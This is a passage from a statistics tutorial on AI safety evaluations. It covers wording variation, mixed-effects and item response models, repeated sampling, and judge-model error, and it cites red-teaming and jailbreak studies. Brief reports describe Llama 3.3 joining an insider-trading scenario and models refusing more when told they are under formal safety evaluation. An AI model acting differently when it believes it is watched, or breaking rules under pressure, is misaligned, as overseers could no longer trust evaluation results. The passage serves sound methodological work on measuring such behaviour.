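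It also helps to generate five new paraphrases for each request instead of applying the same five templates to all of them. The study then contains 1,000 different wordings, and the wording term falls from 4/5 to 4/1,000. Clustering by request is then enough even for a claim about new wordings, and the standard error for A and B stays at about 1.88. Westfall and colleagues make the same point about brain imaging, where the usual analysis is correct if every participant sees different stimuli. However, the researchers can no longer tell which template causes problems.

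When researchers deliberately choose a handful of wordings, it is usually more honest to treat them as fixed. The paper then reports the 4-point average gap with its standard error of 1.88, limits the conclusion to these five wordings, and lists all five gaps. These range from 0.5 to 7.5 points, which should make readers careful about predicting the gap for a sixth wording. The calculation that treats wordings as random can still show how fragile the result is.

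Weighting the wordings by how often people use them makes the average reflect actual use. If 60% of the harmful requests in a company's logs used the original wording and 10% used each of the others, the weighted gap between A and B would be 4.5 points, with a standard error of about 2.0. These weights would soon change, however, because people who want harmful help will switch to whichever wording gets it. For them, a worst-case measure is more relevant than any average.

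### When the original wording is the odd one out

Random-wording models also assume that the wordings are exchangeable, meaning that nothing known in advance sets any of them apart. The original wording of a public benchmark often violates this assumption, because developers may have trained on it.

A model can behave very differently with a published prompt than with rewordings of it. One experiment used a 2024 test scenario that pressures a model to trade on inside information. The experimenters generated 200 versions that they considered equivalent in meaning, 50 in each of four length groups, and ran each version and the published prompt 100 times on each model. Llama 3.3 took part in the insider trading in more than 85% of runs with the published prompt but only 1% with shorter versions. Claude Sonnet 4 refused in every run. Llama 2 took part more often when prompts were longer, and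 its rate with the published prompt was not unusual for a prompt of that length.

If a model breaks the rule in 85 of 100 runs of one prompt, the Wilson interval is 77% to 91%. That estimate is precise for that prompt, but for Llama 3.3 it would have been badly wrong for the shorter versions. The experimenters suspect that the published prompt had entered training data, but they leave the cause open. Length explains at least part of the pattern, because in some models versions about as long as the original also had higher rates than the shorter ones. The much shorter versions may also have put less pressure on the model to break the rule. One scenario can't show how common such outliers are.

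It is still a good reason to report the original wording separately and to base claims about new wordings on the rewritten versions. For A and B, the original wording's gap of 5.0 points lies within the range of the gaps for the rewritten versions. The four rewritten versions have an average gap of 3.75 points. Treating them as a sample of new wordings gives a standard error of about 2.3 and an interval from −0.7 to 8.2.

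## Mixed-effects models and other regressions

Subtracting model B's label from model A's works well when there are two models and every request comes in every wording. With six models, several kinds of wording and some missing responses, researchers more often fit a regression, which is an equation for the probability that a response is unsafe. (This section calls statistical models "regressions" to distinguish them from language models.) A mixed-effects regression also estimates how much that probability varies across requests and wordings.

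### Building the equation

Probabilities must be between 0 and 1, but a sum of effects can fall outside that range. Logistic regression avoids this by adding effects on the log-odds scale. The odds of an unsafe answer are $p/(1-p)$, which is 0.136 for A's 12% and 0.087 for B's 8%. The odds ratio is 1.57, and its natural logarithm, 0.45, is the difference in log-odds between A and B.

Suppose the wordings are of two types, direct and fictional, with several wordings of each type. Let $A$ be 1 for responses from model A and 0 for responses from B, and let $F_j$ be 1 if wording $j$ is fictional. For request $i$ in wording $j$,

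$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 A + \beta_2 F_j + r_{0i} + w_{0j} + (r_{1i} + w_{1j})\,A$$

- $\beta_0$ is the log-odds of an unsafe answer from B to an average request in an average direct wording.
- $\beta_1$ is the gap between A and B, and $\beta_2$ is the effect of a fictional wording. These are fixed effects, with one value for the whole study.
- $r_{0i}$ and $w_{0j}$ are random intercepts. They raise or lower the log-odds for both models on a particular request or wording.
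- $r_{1i}$ and $w_{1j}$ are random slopes. They make the gap between A and B larger or smaller on a particular request or wording.

The fit doesn't treat the 200 request effects as 200 unrelated unknowns. It assumes that they follow a bell curve around zero and estimates the width of the curve, along with the correlation between intercepts and slopes. In lme4, the usual package for the statistical language R, the whole regression is

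```
glmer(unsafe ~ model + wording_type +
        (1 + model | request) + (1 + model | wording),
      data = results, family = binomial)
```

Inside each bracket, `1` is the intercept, `model` is the slope, and the word after the bar names the groups across which they vary. If the paper claims that fictional wordings raise the unsafe rate, the equation also needs a slope for wording type that varies by request. If it claims that fictional wordings affect model A more than model B, the equation also needs the interaction `model:wording_type`.

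The design determines which random slopes are possible. A request can have a slope for `model` because both models answered it, but a wording can't have a slope for `wording_type` because it belongs to only one type, so a random intercept is enough. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) has both situations. It predicts the success of 20,812 simulated attacks from four properties of the instructions that attackers receive, with random intercepts for the instruction template, the risk domain and the target model. Some of these properties are fixed for each template, so the template intercept is enough for them. If every target model faced every kind of instruction, the effect of the instructions could differ between targets, but the formula has no slope for that.

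### What goes wrong without the slopes

Regressions with random intercepts but no random slopes are common in this literature. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026), for example, uses one random intercept per prompt throughout. This accounts for differences in difficulty between prompts, but it assumes that a condition changes the log-odds by the same amount for every prompt.

That assumption matters because a request's intercept affects A and B equally and cancels out of the comparison, while its slope doesn't. A linear regression with intercepts only gives the 4-point gap a standard error of between 1.0 and 1.3 points, depending on which requests account for the 40 joint failures, compared with 1.09 from the naive calculation and 1.88 from clustering by request. The regression therefore understates the standard error about as much as the naive calculation does, even though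 it includes a random effect for every request.

Goldstein-Greenwood (2025), in *Keep it maximal*, compared regressions with and without random slopes on 1,000 simulated data sets, each with 500 observations in 50 clusters. The effect varied from cluster to cluster but averaged zero. A regression with random intercepts alone gave a significant result in 24.2% of the data sets, and one with random slopes did so in 5.1%. The simulation was linear, and the false-positive rate depends on how much the effect varies and how large the clusters are, so the rate in safety studies could differ from 24%.

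Barr and colleagues concluded from similar simulations that researchers testing a hypothesis should include every random effect that the design justifies. But *Balancing Type I Error and Power in Linear Mixed Models* (2015) found that such "maximal" regressions miss more real effects, even when they exactly match the process that generated the data. It recommends leaving out terms that the data don't support. The disagreement is mostly about the less important terms. For a comparison of two models on 200 requests, the slope for `model` by request is the one term I expect both sides to include, since the earlier estimates show that the gap varies a lot between requests.

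### From odds ratios to percentage points

The difference in percentage points implied by an odds ratio depends on the starting rate. With the odds ratio of 1.57 between A and B, a rate of 1% becomes 1.6%, 8% becomes 12%, and 50% becomes 61%.

An odds ratio from a mixed regression compares the two models on the same request in the same wording, so it can differ from the odds ratio between their overall rates. Suppose that A's odds of an unsafe answer are three times B's on every request. On half the requests, B is unsafe 1% of the time and A 2.9%. On the other half, B is unsafe 50% of the time and A 75%. The overall rates are then 25.5% for B and 39.0% for A, giving an odds ratio of only 1.9. Both odds ratios are correct. They differ because averaging probabilities over requests of very different difficulty pulls the odds ratio towards 1.

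For A and B, suppose the random intercepts for requests have a standard deviation of 2 on the log-odds scale and the slopes are negligible. The overall rates of 12% and 8% then correspond to these values:

| | A | B | Gap (points) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A request of average difficulty | 4.2% | 2.3% | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Average over all requests | 12% | 8% | 4.0 | 1.6 |

To estimate the models' unsafe rates, the researcher averages each model's predicted probability over the whole range of request and wording effects. The bottom row shows these averages and the gap between them. Repeating the calculation for many plausible values of the coefficients gives an interval. A common mistake is to set the random effects to zero, convert the log-odds to probabilities, and report the results as the unsafe rates. This gives the top row, which understates both rates and the gap.

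A rough formula connects the two kinds of odds ratio. If the random intercepts have a total variance of $\sigma^2$, then

$$\beta_{\text{overall}} \approx \frac{\beta_{\text{mixed}}}{\sqrt{1 + 0.35\,\sigma^2}}$$

Published results follow the formula closely. *Same Model, Different Weakness* (Ford, Van Doren and colleagues, 2026) reports that attacks succeeded in 41.2% of trials on Pixtral Large and 11.3% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, an odds ratio of 5.5. Its mixed regression gives an odds ratio of 11.6, which the formula converts to 5.5 using the standard deviation between prompts of 1.74. The regression and raw odds ratios differ even more in the study's predecessor, *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025). Its coefficient for Pixtral 12B against GPT-4o is 4.27, an odds ratio of about 71, while the raw success rates on prompts with images were 61.2% and 8.4%, an odds ratio of 17.

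A reader given only "odds ratio 71" can't tell how much of it comes from the difference between the models and how much from variation among the prompts. For the same reason, odds ratios from mixed regressions are hard to compare across benchmarks. Papers should always report the raw rates and the difference in percentage points alongside them.

### Generalized estimating equations and the Indic-language study

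Generalized estimating equations (GEE) estimate the overall odds ratio directly, using fixed effects but no random effects. The researcher guesses how results within a request are correlated, and the software uses that guess to weight the data. The standard errors are calculated from the observed variation between requests, so they remain valid in large samples even if the guess is wrong. GEE is therefore the regression version of clustered standard errors and has the same weakness when there are few clusters.

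Garg and colleagues used generalized estimating equations (GEE) to combine results that they had tested one model and language at a time with McNemar and Cochran tests. Each model gave 5,970 responses to harmful prompts. The regression treated all responses derived from each of the 199 original prompts as one cluster, so its p-values are based on 199 independent units.

Telling a model that it was in a formal safety evaluation raised refusals of harmful prompts by 13.8 points on average. The increase was significant in 23 of the 24 combinations of model and language. The GEE odds ratios ranged from 2.35 for Sarvam-M to 3.45 for Qwen3-32B. Sarvam-M's refusal rate, averaged over the six languages, rose from 79.7% to 90.2%. The odds ratio between those two averages is also 2.35, as expected, because GEE describes overall rates.

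Garg and colleagues also ran 200 harmless prompts, and whether the evaluation note affected these more than harmful ones depends on the scale. In Kannada, the note raised Gemma-3-27B's refusals of harmful prompts from 93% to 98% and of harmless prompts from 14.5% to 25.5%. The increase in percentage points was more than twice as large for harmless prompts, but the odds ratio was larger for harmful ones (3.7 versus 2.0). The odds scale accounts for the fact that refusals of harmful prompts could rise by at most 7 points. But someone asking harmless questions in Kannada still gets 11 more refusals per hundred. Any claim that one group is "more affected" than another therefore needs to specify the scale, and they sensibly report both.

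### 363 scenarios and 18 raters

Human raters can disagree about whether a response is harmful, which adds another source of variation. Ford and colleagues had attackers write 363 scenarios, each with a text-only version and a version with an image, and had translators put them into Mexican Spanish. Four models responded to every version in both languages. Nine English-speaking raters scored the English responses and nine Spanish-speaking raters scored the Spanish ones, all on a scale from 1 to 5, for a total of 52,272 ratings. The study counted an attack as successful if the rating was above 1.

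The regression for the harm ratings has crossed random intercepts, meaning that each scenario appears with many raters and each rater with many scenarios:

```
harm_rating ~ model * modality * language + age + gender +
              (1 | prompt) + (1 | rater)
```

The rater term accounts for some raters being stricter than others. All 18 raters scored both GPT-5 and Claude, so a strict rater affects both models' scores and the effect mostly cancels out. The odds ratio for more severe harm from GPT-5 than from Claude is 1.30, with a narrow interval of 1.20 to 1.40. Different raters scored Claude's Spanish and English responses. The odds ratio for that comparison is 1.06, with a wide interval of 0.66 to 1.71, because strict scoring by the nine Spanish-speaking raters would look the same as a difference between the languages.

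The regression has no random slopes, however, and no term for the individual response, so nine ratings of one response count almost as nine separate pieces of evidence about the model. This hardly matters for a difference as large as that between Pixtral and Claude, but it could matter for smaller ones. On Spanish text-only prompts, the attack success rate was 10.5% for GPT-5 and 12.3% for Claude, each based on 363 responses. The study classes this difference as credible, with an odds ratio of 0.80 and an interval of 0.67 to 0.94. If raters always agreed, the unpaired standard error of the difference would be 2.4 points, which is larger than the difference itself. Rater disagreement and pairing both make the correct standard error smaller than that, but the published interval is probably still too narrow.

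### When the fit fails

Safety data cause trouble for these regressions because unsafe answers are rare and wordings are few.

Model C gave no unsafe answers to the 200 original requests, so its estimated log-odds of an unsafe answer are minus infinity. The software keeps lowering C's coefficient until it stops, then typically prints a huge negative number, an even larger standard error and a p-value near 1. A paired test still shows a clear difference, because model A gave unsafe answers to 24 of the same requests, and the exact McNemar p-value for a split of 24 to 0 is about one in eight million. *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026) had this problem with Claude, against which no attack succeeded in one condition. The paper treats the resulting large contrast as descriptive and bases its conclusions on paired tests.

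A Bayesian prior keeps the coefficient finite. Ford and colleagues gave every fixed effect a bell-shaped prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of 2, which leaves about a 5% chance of an effect beyond 4 in either direction. With a zero count, though, the data can only show that C's rate is not high. The estimate of how far it falls below A's rate depends on the prior, so a researcher should repeat the analysis with a wider and a narrower prior.

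The lme4 software reports a "singular fit" when it estimates a random effect's variance as zero or a correlation as 1 or −1. A variance estimate of zero doesn't show that wordings don't matter, though many users read it that way. If the gap between A and B really does vary across wordings with a standard deviation of 2 points, the estimate from the previous section, then in about 21% of studies with five wordings and 200 requests the observed gaps would vary no more than chance alone predicts, and the estimate would be zero. The standard error for new wordings would then be too small, at 1.88 instead of 2.08. A Bayesian fit averages over plausible values of the standard deviation instead of choosing one, but with five wordings the result depends heavily on the prior for that standard deviation.

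**Too few wordings.** The term `(1 + model | wording)` asks for two standard deviations and a correlation, which is a lot to learn from five wordings. The p-values that `glmer` prints also use a bell curve, with no allowance for the small number. The simplest remedy is to treat the wordings as fixed:

```
glmer(unsafe ~ model * wording + (1 + model | request), ...)
```

The conclusion then covers only these five. If the study used only the original wording, with one response per model, the regression must also omit the slope by request, because the data can't separate it from the randomness of single responses. McNemar's test doesn't require separating the two.

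Sometimes the software fails to converge, meaning that it can't find a best set of estimates. *Parsimonious Mixed Models* (Bates, Kliegl and colleagues, 2015) shows that the cause is usually a regression too complex for the data, and seldom a poor algorithm. The paper says this also applies to Bayesian versions with weak priors, so switching to one doesn't supply the missing information. It is better to drop the correlations between intercepts and slopes first, then the intercept or slope for wordings, and to keep the slope for the comparison of interest as long as possible. Dropping that slope often removes the convergence warning, but it often makes the p-value smaller too.

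If the other models fail and the design is complete, a linear regression on the 1,000 paired differences is a good alternative. Fitting `lmer(difference ~ 1 + (1 | request) + (1 | wording))` gives the 4-point gap and its standard error of 2.08 without converting from odds ratios.

### HiBayES and partial pooling

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has built a software package for Bayesian regressions of this kind. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) recommend it in *HiBayES*, particularly for tests with fewer than 20 results per group, which are common when a single task costs hundreds of dollars to run.

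The main idea is partial pooling. If a model has answered only eight requests about weapons, its unsafe rate on them is a poor estimate, while its rate across all topics doesn't show how weapons differ from fraud. A hierarchical regression combines the two rates by assuming, as the Bayesian model of Bowyer and colleagues does, that the topics' rates scatter around a common average. The less data a topic has, the more its estimate moves towards that average.

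The package can also handle tasks that a model nearly always passes or nearly always fails. Luettgau and colleagues found this pattern in 11,650 attempts by four models at GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for AI assistants. An ordinary logistic regression fitted the data badly, and a beta-binomial regression, in which success probabilities vary according to a beta distribution, predicted them better. Repeated responses to harmful requests could easily follow the same pattern, with some requests that always work and many that never do.

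The amount of pooling depends on the prior for how much groups differ. In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 47% of coding questions and 84% of reasoning questions right, a difference of 1.8 in log-odds. The prior had put 95% of its weight on a standard deviation below 0.2 between such domains. The roughly 8,000 answers were enough to outweigh this prior, but with only ten answers per domain it would have pulled the two scores close together.

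Under one of the paper's rules, two models are equivalent if one model's 95% interval lies entirely inside the other's. This rule is unreliable because very little data can satisfy it. Suppose a new model gave no unsafe answers to ten requests. With a uniform prior, its interval would run from 0% to 24%, which contains model A's interval of roughly 10% to 14%, so the two models would count as equivalent.

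### Simple standard errors or full regressions

Miller argues for simple formulas because they need few assumptions and anyone can check them. A clustered standard error for a paired difference is already in percentage points and requires neither a prior nor a fitting procedure that might fail to converge. When every model answers every request in every wording, a regression adds little to the estimate of the gap between models.

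Luettgau and colleagues reply that many evaluations are too small for large-sample formulas, and that averaging before testing discards information about where the variation comes from. In *Analyzing LLM Evaluations*, Kuhn and Couch (2025) call Miller's paper "not wrong statistically, but very myopic". They point out that standard regressions have existed for half a century and already cover graded scores, rankings, multiple raters and families of models, so evaluators don't need a new formula for each design.

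In their own example, they compared three models on 25 programming questions, with three runs of each, and fitted a regression with a random intercept per question and no random slopes. They report a 92.3% probability that Claude 4 Sonnet is better than GPT 4.1. That figure is probably too high for a claim about new questions, because the regression assumes that the gap between the two models, in log-odds, is the same on every question. Averaging the three runs and running a paired t-test on the 25 differences would have avoided this assumption.

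The best evidence for regressions comes from NIST's study of 22 models, which tested them on simulated data and on answers to GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (mainly reasoning) and Global-MMLU Lite (general knowledge in many languages). Mixed regressions and simple averages gave similar estimates of generalized accuracy, but the regressions gave narrower intervals. On GPQA-Diamond, part of that improvement did not require regression, since a regression-free method that used repeated runs of each question also gave narrower intervals than the simple average, though not as narrow as the mixed regression's.

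NIST adds the condition that the regression must be well specified. The usual assumption that difficulty follows a bell curve may be reasonable for science questions, but it is more doubtful for harmful requests if most of them never work and a few always do. NIST also notes that regressions offer some ways to check their assumptions. The fitted difficulties can be useful in themselves. They showed that GPQA's chemistry questions were especially hard for the 22 models, and that the question writers' difficulty labels had little relation to how hard the questions were for the models. In a safety benchmark, fitted difficulties could help identify requests that no model treats as harmful.

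For a comparison like A against B, the paired difference with a clustered standard error is the safer main result, and a regression is a useful second analysis. *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* uses the two methods this way. The regression should be the main analysis when the design is badly unbalanced or the question is about the variation itself. If the two methods disagree sharply on a complete design, the first thing to check is whether the regression is missing a slope.

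### Item response models

Psychologists who design exams use a close relative of these regressions to estimate the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, applied it to 192 language models and eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 items. The probability that model $m$ gives the desired response to item $j$ is

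$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_j(\theta_m - b_j)}}$$

Here $\theta_m$ is the model's ability, $b_j$ is the item's difficulty, and $a_j$ is its discrimination, or how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. If all the $a_j$ were equal, this would be a logistic regression with intercepts for models and items and no slopes. Statistical tests rejected that version on all eight benchmarks.

Discrimination works as a restricted random slope. The gap between A and B on item $j$ is $a_j(\theta_A - \theta_B)$, which varies in size but always favours the same model if discriminations are positive. A single ability per model therefore can't easily account for the invented data, in which B failed in all five wordings of four requests on which A never failed, even though A was less safe overall.

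Real models don't fit on one scale either. A single factor explained 47% of the variance in abilities across the eight benchmarks, and three factors explained 77%. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues call these three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Models that refused more of the harmful requests in HarmBench and SORRY-Bench tended to do worse on OR-Bench-Hard, which tests over-refusal.

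Zero counts cause the same problem here as in other logistic regressions. If every model passes an item, the item's difficulty estimate diverges, and if an item divides the models perfectly, its discrimination estimate diverges. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues checked how stable the estimates were by splitting the models into two halves and fitting each half separately. On the benchmark AdvBench, the 25 most discriminating items in one half kept only 28% of their discrimination in the other. Adding priors raised this to 68%.

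Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, use item response theory to rank models whose ordinary scores are nearly the same. On one benchmark of 1,000 items, 67 of 77 models scored above 95%, and their estimated abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. The highest estimates need caution, because a model that scores 99.9% has failed only one item, so its estimated ability depends heavily on the prior and on which item it failed.

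Item response models need results from dozens of other language models before they can be used to assess a new one, so they are of little direct use to someone who has results only for A and B. They are more useful for choosing the requests. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that about ten items, selected one at a time to suit the model under test, were enough to recover its full score on several of the benchmarks.

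## Repeated responses and imperfect judges

The calculations so far use one response per prompt and treat the judge's labels as correct. But a language model normally chooses each word partly at random, so its answers to the same prompt vary. Collecting more responses averages out this variation but doesn't correct the judge's mistakes. If those mistakes are the only cause of a gap between models, more responses can make the gap look increasingly certain.

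### Variation between prompts and within a prompt

Let $x_i$ be the probability that a model gives an unsafe answer to prompt $i$. If a researcher collects $K$ responses to each of $n$ independent prompts and averages them, the variance of the unsafe rate is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left[\mathrm{Var}(x_i) + \frac{\mathrm{E}[x_i(1-x_i)]}{K}\right]$$

The first term comes from differences between prompts, and repeating the same prompts doesn't change it. The second term comes from the randomness of responses to a fixed prompt, and it shrinks as $K$ grows.

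Miller works this out for probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. The first term is then 1/12 and the second is 1/6 for a single response, so using $K$ responses instead of one multiplies the variance by $(1 + 2/K)/3$. Two responses per prompt cut it by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of responses can cut it by more than two thirds.

If a model always fails on the same 12% of requests, collecting repeated responses to each request adds no information. If it has a 12% chance of failing on any request, collecting ten responses per request instead of one cuts the variance of the estimated failure rate by 90%. Running a few dozen prompts several times each would show which case is closer to the model's actual behavior.

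Treating ten responses to each of 200 requests as a sample of 2,000 is the same mistake as treating five wordings as five requests. In Miller's example with ten responses per prompt, the pooled formula gives a standard error half as large as the correct one. The same remedy applies, which is to calculate the standard error from each prompt's average, still clustering by request if there are several wordings.

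Repeated responses can help a comparison between two models more than they help an estimate of a single model's rate, because pairing has already removed much of the variation between prompts. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured the variation between questions and the randomness of answers for many pairs of models on tests of ability. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, the choice of questions typically contributed less than half as much to the standard error of a paired difference as the randomness of single answers did. On HumanEval, which has 164 programming questions, two typical models needed a gap of about 11 points for significance with unpaired single answers, 8 with pairing, and 2 to 4 with pairing and averaging over repeated answers.

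Repeated responses would help less in the invented data, where differences between requests account for 2.9 of the 3.5 squared points of variance in the gap between A and B. Even unlimited responses to each request would only lower the standard error from 1.88 points to about 1.7. The best way to divide a budget between new requests and repeated responses therefore depends on the data.

### Why lowering the temperature is not a remedy

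Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next word. At temperature 0, the model always picks the most likely word, and many researchers use that setting to make their results repeatable. Miller advises against it unless people will use the model at temperature 0.

His argument uses true-or-false questions that a model answers in one word. Suppose again that the probabilities of a correct answer are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature 0, every probability above one half becomes 1 and every probability below one half becomes 0. The randomness within a question disappears, but the variance between questions triples from 1/12 to 1/4. An estimate from one answer per question is no more precise than before, and averaging repeated answers can no longer improve it.

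Temperature can also change the unsafe rate itself. If a model had a 10% chance of answering "yes" to each of a set of dangerous yes-or-no questions at its ordinary temperature, it would never answer "yes" at temperature 0. A test at temperature 0 would therefore measure an unsafe rate of 0%, while ordinary users would get one unsafe answer in ten.

With longer answers, it is hard to predict whether a higher temperature will raise or lower the failure rate. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) found that the failure rate of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, fell from about 8% at temperature 0 to about 3% at 0.8. The rates of three other models hardly changed.

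### How often refusals change

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful prompts to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered each prompt 20 times, once for each combination of four temperatures and five random seeds (the numbers that start the random draws), for 70,080 responses in all. A judge labelled each response as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts got more than one label across the 20 responses.

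That range combines results from different temperatures. When only the seed changed, 13% to 24% of prompts got more than one label at temperature 1, and 5% to 12% did at temperature 0. In principle the seed shouldn't matter at temperature 0, but small differences in how graphics chips round numbers can change which word the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then diverge. Qwen 2.5 7B gave word-for-word identical responses across seeds for only 17.6% of prompts.

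Using three labels also makes the models look less stable than counting only unsafe answers would. Averaged over the models, 24.9% of prompts changed label under the three-way scheme, 17.8% when partial help counted as compliance, and 11.4% when it counted as refusal. Instability also varied widely by topic. For Llama 3.1 8B, 89% of the copyright-related prompts were unstable by Larsen's threshold (fewer than 16 of 20 responses with the same label), but none of the 15 prompts about self-harm were.

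Larsen recommends at least three responses per prompt, because a single response matched the majority label of all 20 responses only 92.4% of the time. This is a good reason to repeat a prompt when the conclusion is about that prompt. But it doesn't show that a study with one response per prompt gets the overall unsafe rate wrong, since the mismatches can go either way and the average over prompts is correct in expectation for any number of responses. Taking a majority vote would introduce a bias, because a prompt that draws an unsafe answer 30% of the time would count as safe, given enough responses.

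Broadwater used fewer prompts but collected more responses to each. The study tested four models on 90 prompts, five from each of 18 risk categories. It first scored three responses per prompt at temperature 0, as an ordinary benchmark might, and then collected 100 per prompt at the same temperature and fewer at two higher temperatures. With three responses per prompt, Gemma 3N E4B and GPT-OSS-20B got nearly equal safety scores, 0.978 and 0.989. With 100 responses per prompt, their failure rates were 19.5% and 7.8%.

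Broadwater concludes that shallow testing hides real differences in reliability. But three responses and 100 responses at the same temperature estimate the same average, so the number of responses can't explain a discrepancy of this size. The scoring rules don't explain it either. They give half credit to a response that neither clearly refuses nor gives harmful help, but applying them to Gemma's 100-response labels still yields only 0.88. That is about six standard errors below 0.978, so something else probably changed between the two runs, perhaps the judging. Repetition does reveal which prompts fail occasionally, and so how many fail at least once in many tries, but that is a different measure from the average.

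The study also shows that a large number of responses can carry little information when they come from few prompts. Gemma's rate of 19.5% comes from 9,000 responses to 90 prompts, and the pooled formula gives it a standard error of 0.4 points. If each prompt always got the same label, the correct standard error would be 4.2 points. The actual figure is somewhere between the two. Broadwater sensibly resamples prompts to compute intervals for the effect of temperature.

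The comparison between Gemma and GPT-OSS depends heavily on what counts as a failure. When only harmful content counted, Gemma failed 5.4% of the time and GPT-OSS 1.3%, a ratio of about 4. Adding responses that never clearly refused raised the rates to 19.5% and 1.7%, a ratio of 11. Adding gibberish, which only GPT-OSS produced, lowered the ratio to 2.5.

### How a judge can create a gap

Suppose now that everyone agrees on a definition of an unsafe response. The judge's sensitivity, $s_1$, is the share of truly unsafe responses that it labels unsafe. Its specificity, $s_0$, is the share of truly safe responses that it labels safe. If the true unsafe rate is $\theta$, the rate that the judge reports is on average

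$$p = s_1\theta + (1 - s_0)(1 - \theta)$$

The first term counts the unsafe responses that the judge catches, and the second counts its false alarms. If the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98%, a model that never gives harmful help will appear to do so 2% of the time. This judge overstates any true rate below 16.7% and understates any rate above it.

If the judge has the same two error rates on both models, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by $s_1 + s_0 - 1$, here 0.88, so the errors make a real difference look smaller but can't create a false one.

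Errors that differ between models can. Take a case in which A and B are both truly unsafe on 10% of prompts, and the judge has a sensitivity of 90% on both. Its specificity is 98% on A's answers but only 95% on B's, perhaps because B discusses dangerous topics at length while declining to help. The reported rates are then

$$p_A = 0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.02 \times 0.9 = 10.8\%, \qquad p_B = 0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.05 \times 0.9 = 13.5\%$$

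The true gap is zero, but the reported gap is 2.7 points. If the observed rates exactly matched these values, an unpaired test on independent prompts would give a p-value of 0.41 with 200 prompts per model, 0.06 with 1,000 and 0.00004 with 5,000. More data therefore makes the false gap more significant. Pairing, clustering and repeated responses don't help, because they deal with random variation and leave the mislabelling in the estimate.

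Specificity matters so much here because 90% of the responses are safe, so even a small false-alarm rate produces many false alarms. A difference in specificity could also produce the 4-point gap in the invented data. If the judge's sensitivity were 90% for both models, but its specificity were 93.7% on A's answers and 98% on B's, two models with a true unsafe rate of 6.8% would show rates of 12% and 8%.

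The judge's sensitivity matters more for a model such as C, which had no unsafe labels in 200 requests. The upper limit of 1.8% applies to the rate of unsafe labels. The true rate of unsafe answers can be up to $1/s_1$ times as high, so its upper limit is 2.0% if the judge detects 90% of unsafe answers and 3.7% if it detects half.

### The same answers under different judges

Small changes to a judge's instructions can change its error rates substantially. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, collected one response from each of six models to each of 400 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard benchmark. One judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then labelled the same responses under 12 sets of instructions. Each set asked for either a claim-by-claim check or an overall verdict, with or without an expert persona for the judge, and each of these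 four combinations had three wordings. All 12 sets used the same definition of harm.

DeepSeek V3's harmful rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% across the 12 sets of instructions. Most of that range came from wording alone. Two sets that both asked for a claim-by-claim check by an expert gave 13.3% and 33.3%. GPT-4.1's rate stayed between 3.2% and 5.2%.

DeepSeek V3 was the least safe model under every set of instructions, but some other models changed order. GLM-5 scored nearly 4 points less safe than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on average under the claim-by-claim instructions, but the two scored equally under the overall-verdict instructions. Apart from chance, a judge with the same error rates on every model would keep them in the same order, so the error rates here seem to differ between models in the way that creates false gaps.

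Copyright requests made up a quarter of the set, and the share judged harmful varied by 39.6 points depending on the instructions, compared with at most 5.4 points in any other category. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether paraphrasing a protected text is harmful at all, which may also be why Larsen's copyright prompts were so unstable. Zhang had no human labels, so can't say which instructions were most accurate.

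Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, varied the whole scoring method. They collected one response from each of 13 open models to every prompt in five safety benchmarks, then scored all the responses with each benchmark's scorer. On the prompts from one benchmark, ForbiddenQuestions, the average unsafe rate was 97% with its own scorer, which flags almost anything that resembles an answer. With the other four scorers, the rates for the same responses were 45%, 35%, 29% and 12%.

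Models' unsafe rates had a median standard deviation of 15.5 points when only the scorer changed and 9.9 points when only the prompts changed. The scorer mattered more for 8 of the 13 models, with a p-value of 0.05, which Khan and Hadfield-Menell call suggestive. The safest and least safe models mostly kept their ranks, but one model adapted for finance moved across nine of the 13.

Some of these differences are disagreements about what counts as harm. Correcting for sensitivity and specificity cannot settle them, because researchers must decide what a correct label is before they can define either quantity.

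### Correcting with human labels

Researchers usually check a judge by having people label a sample of responses and reporting how well the judge agrees with them, often as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. In the worked case, where the judge's errors produced a false gap of 2.7 points, the judge would agree with accurate human labels on 96% of responses, with a kappa of 0.79, which would satisfy most researchers.

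Arawjo found in simulations that tests on uncorrected judge labels can produce far too many false positives even when agreement is high. In one setting with yes-or-no labels, the false positive rate was about 37% despite a kappa of 0.81. For several agreement measures on graded scores, the risk was highest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90. High agreement means that the judge's errors are small on average, but they can still distort a comparison if they favour one side.

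A better use of the human labels is to estimate the judge's error rates and undo their effect. Solving the earlier formula for the true rate gives

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\hat p + \hat s_0 - 1}{\hat s_1 + \hat s_0 - 1}$$

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It gives (0.108 − 0.02)/0.88 = 10% for A and (0.135 − 0.05)/0.85 = 10% for B.

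The hats are a reminder that the error rates are themselves estimates from a limited number of human labels. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, include that uncertainty in the variance. With $n$ judged responses, and a separate human-labelled sample containing $m_1$ unsafe and $m_0$ safe responses, it is approximately

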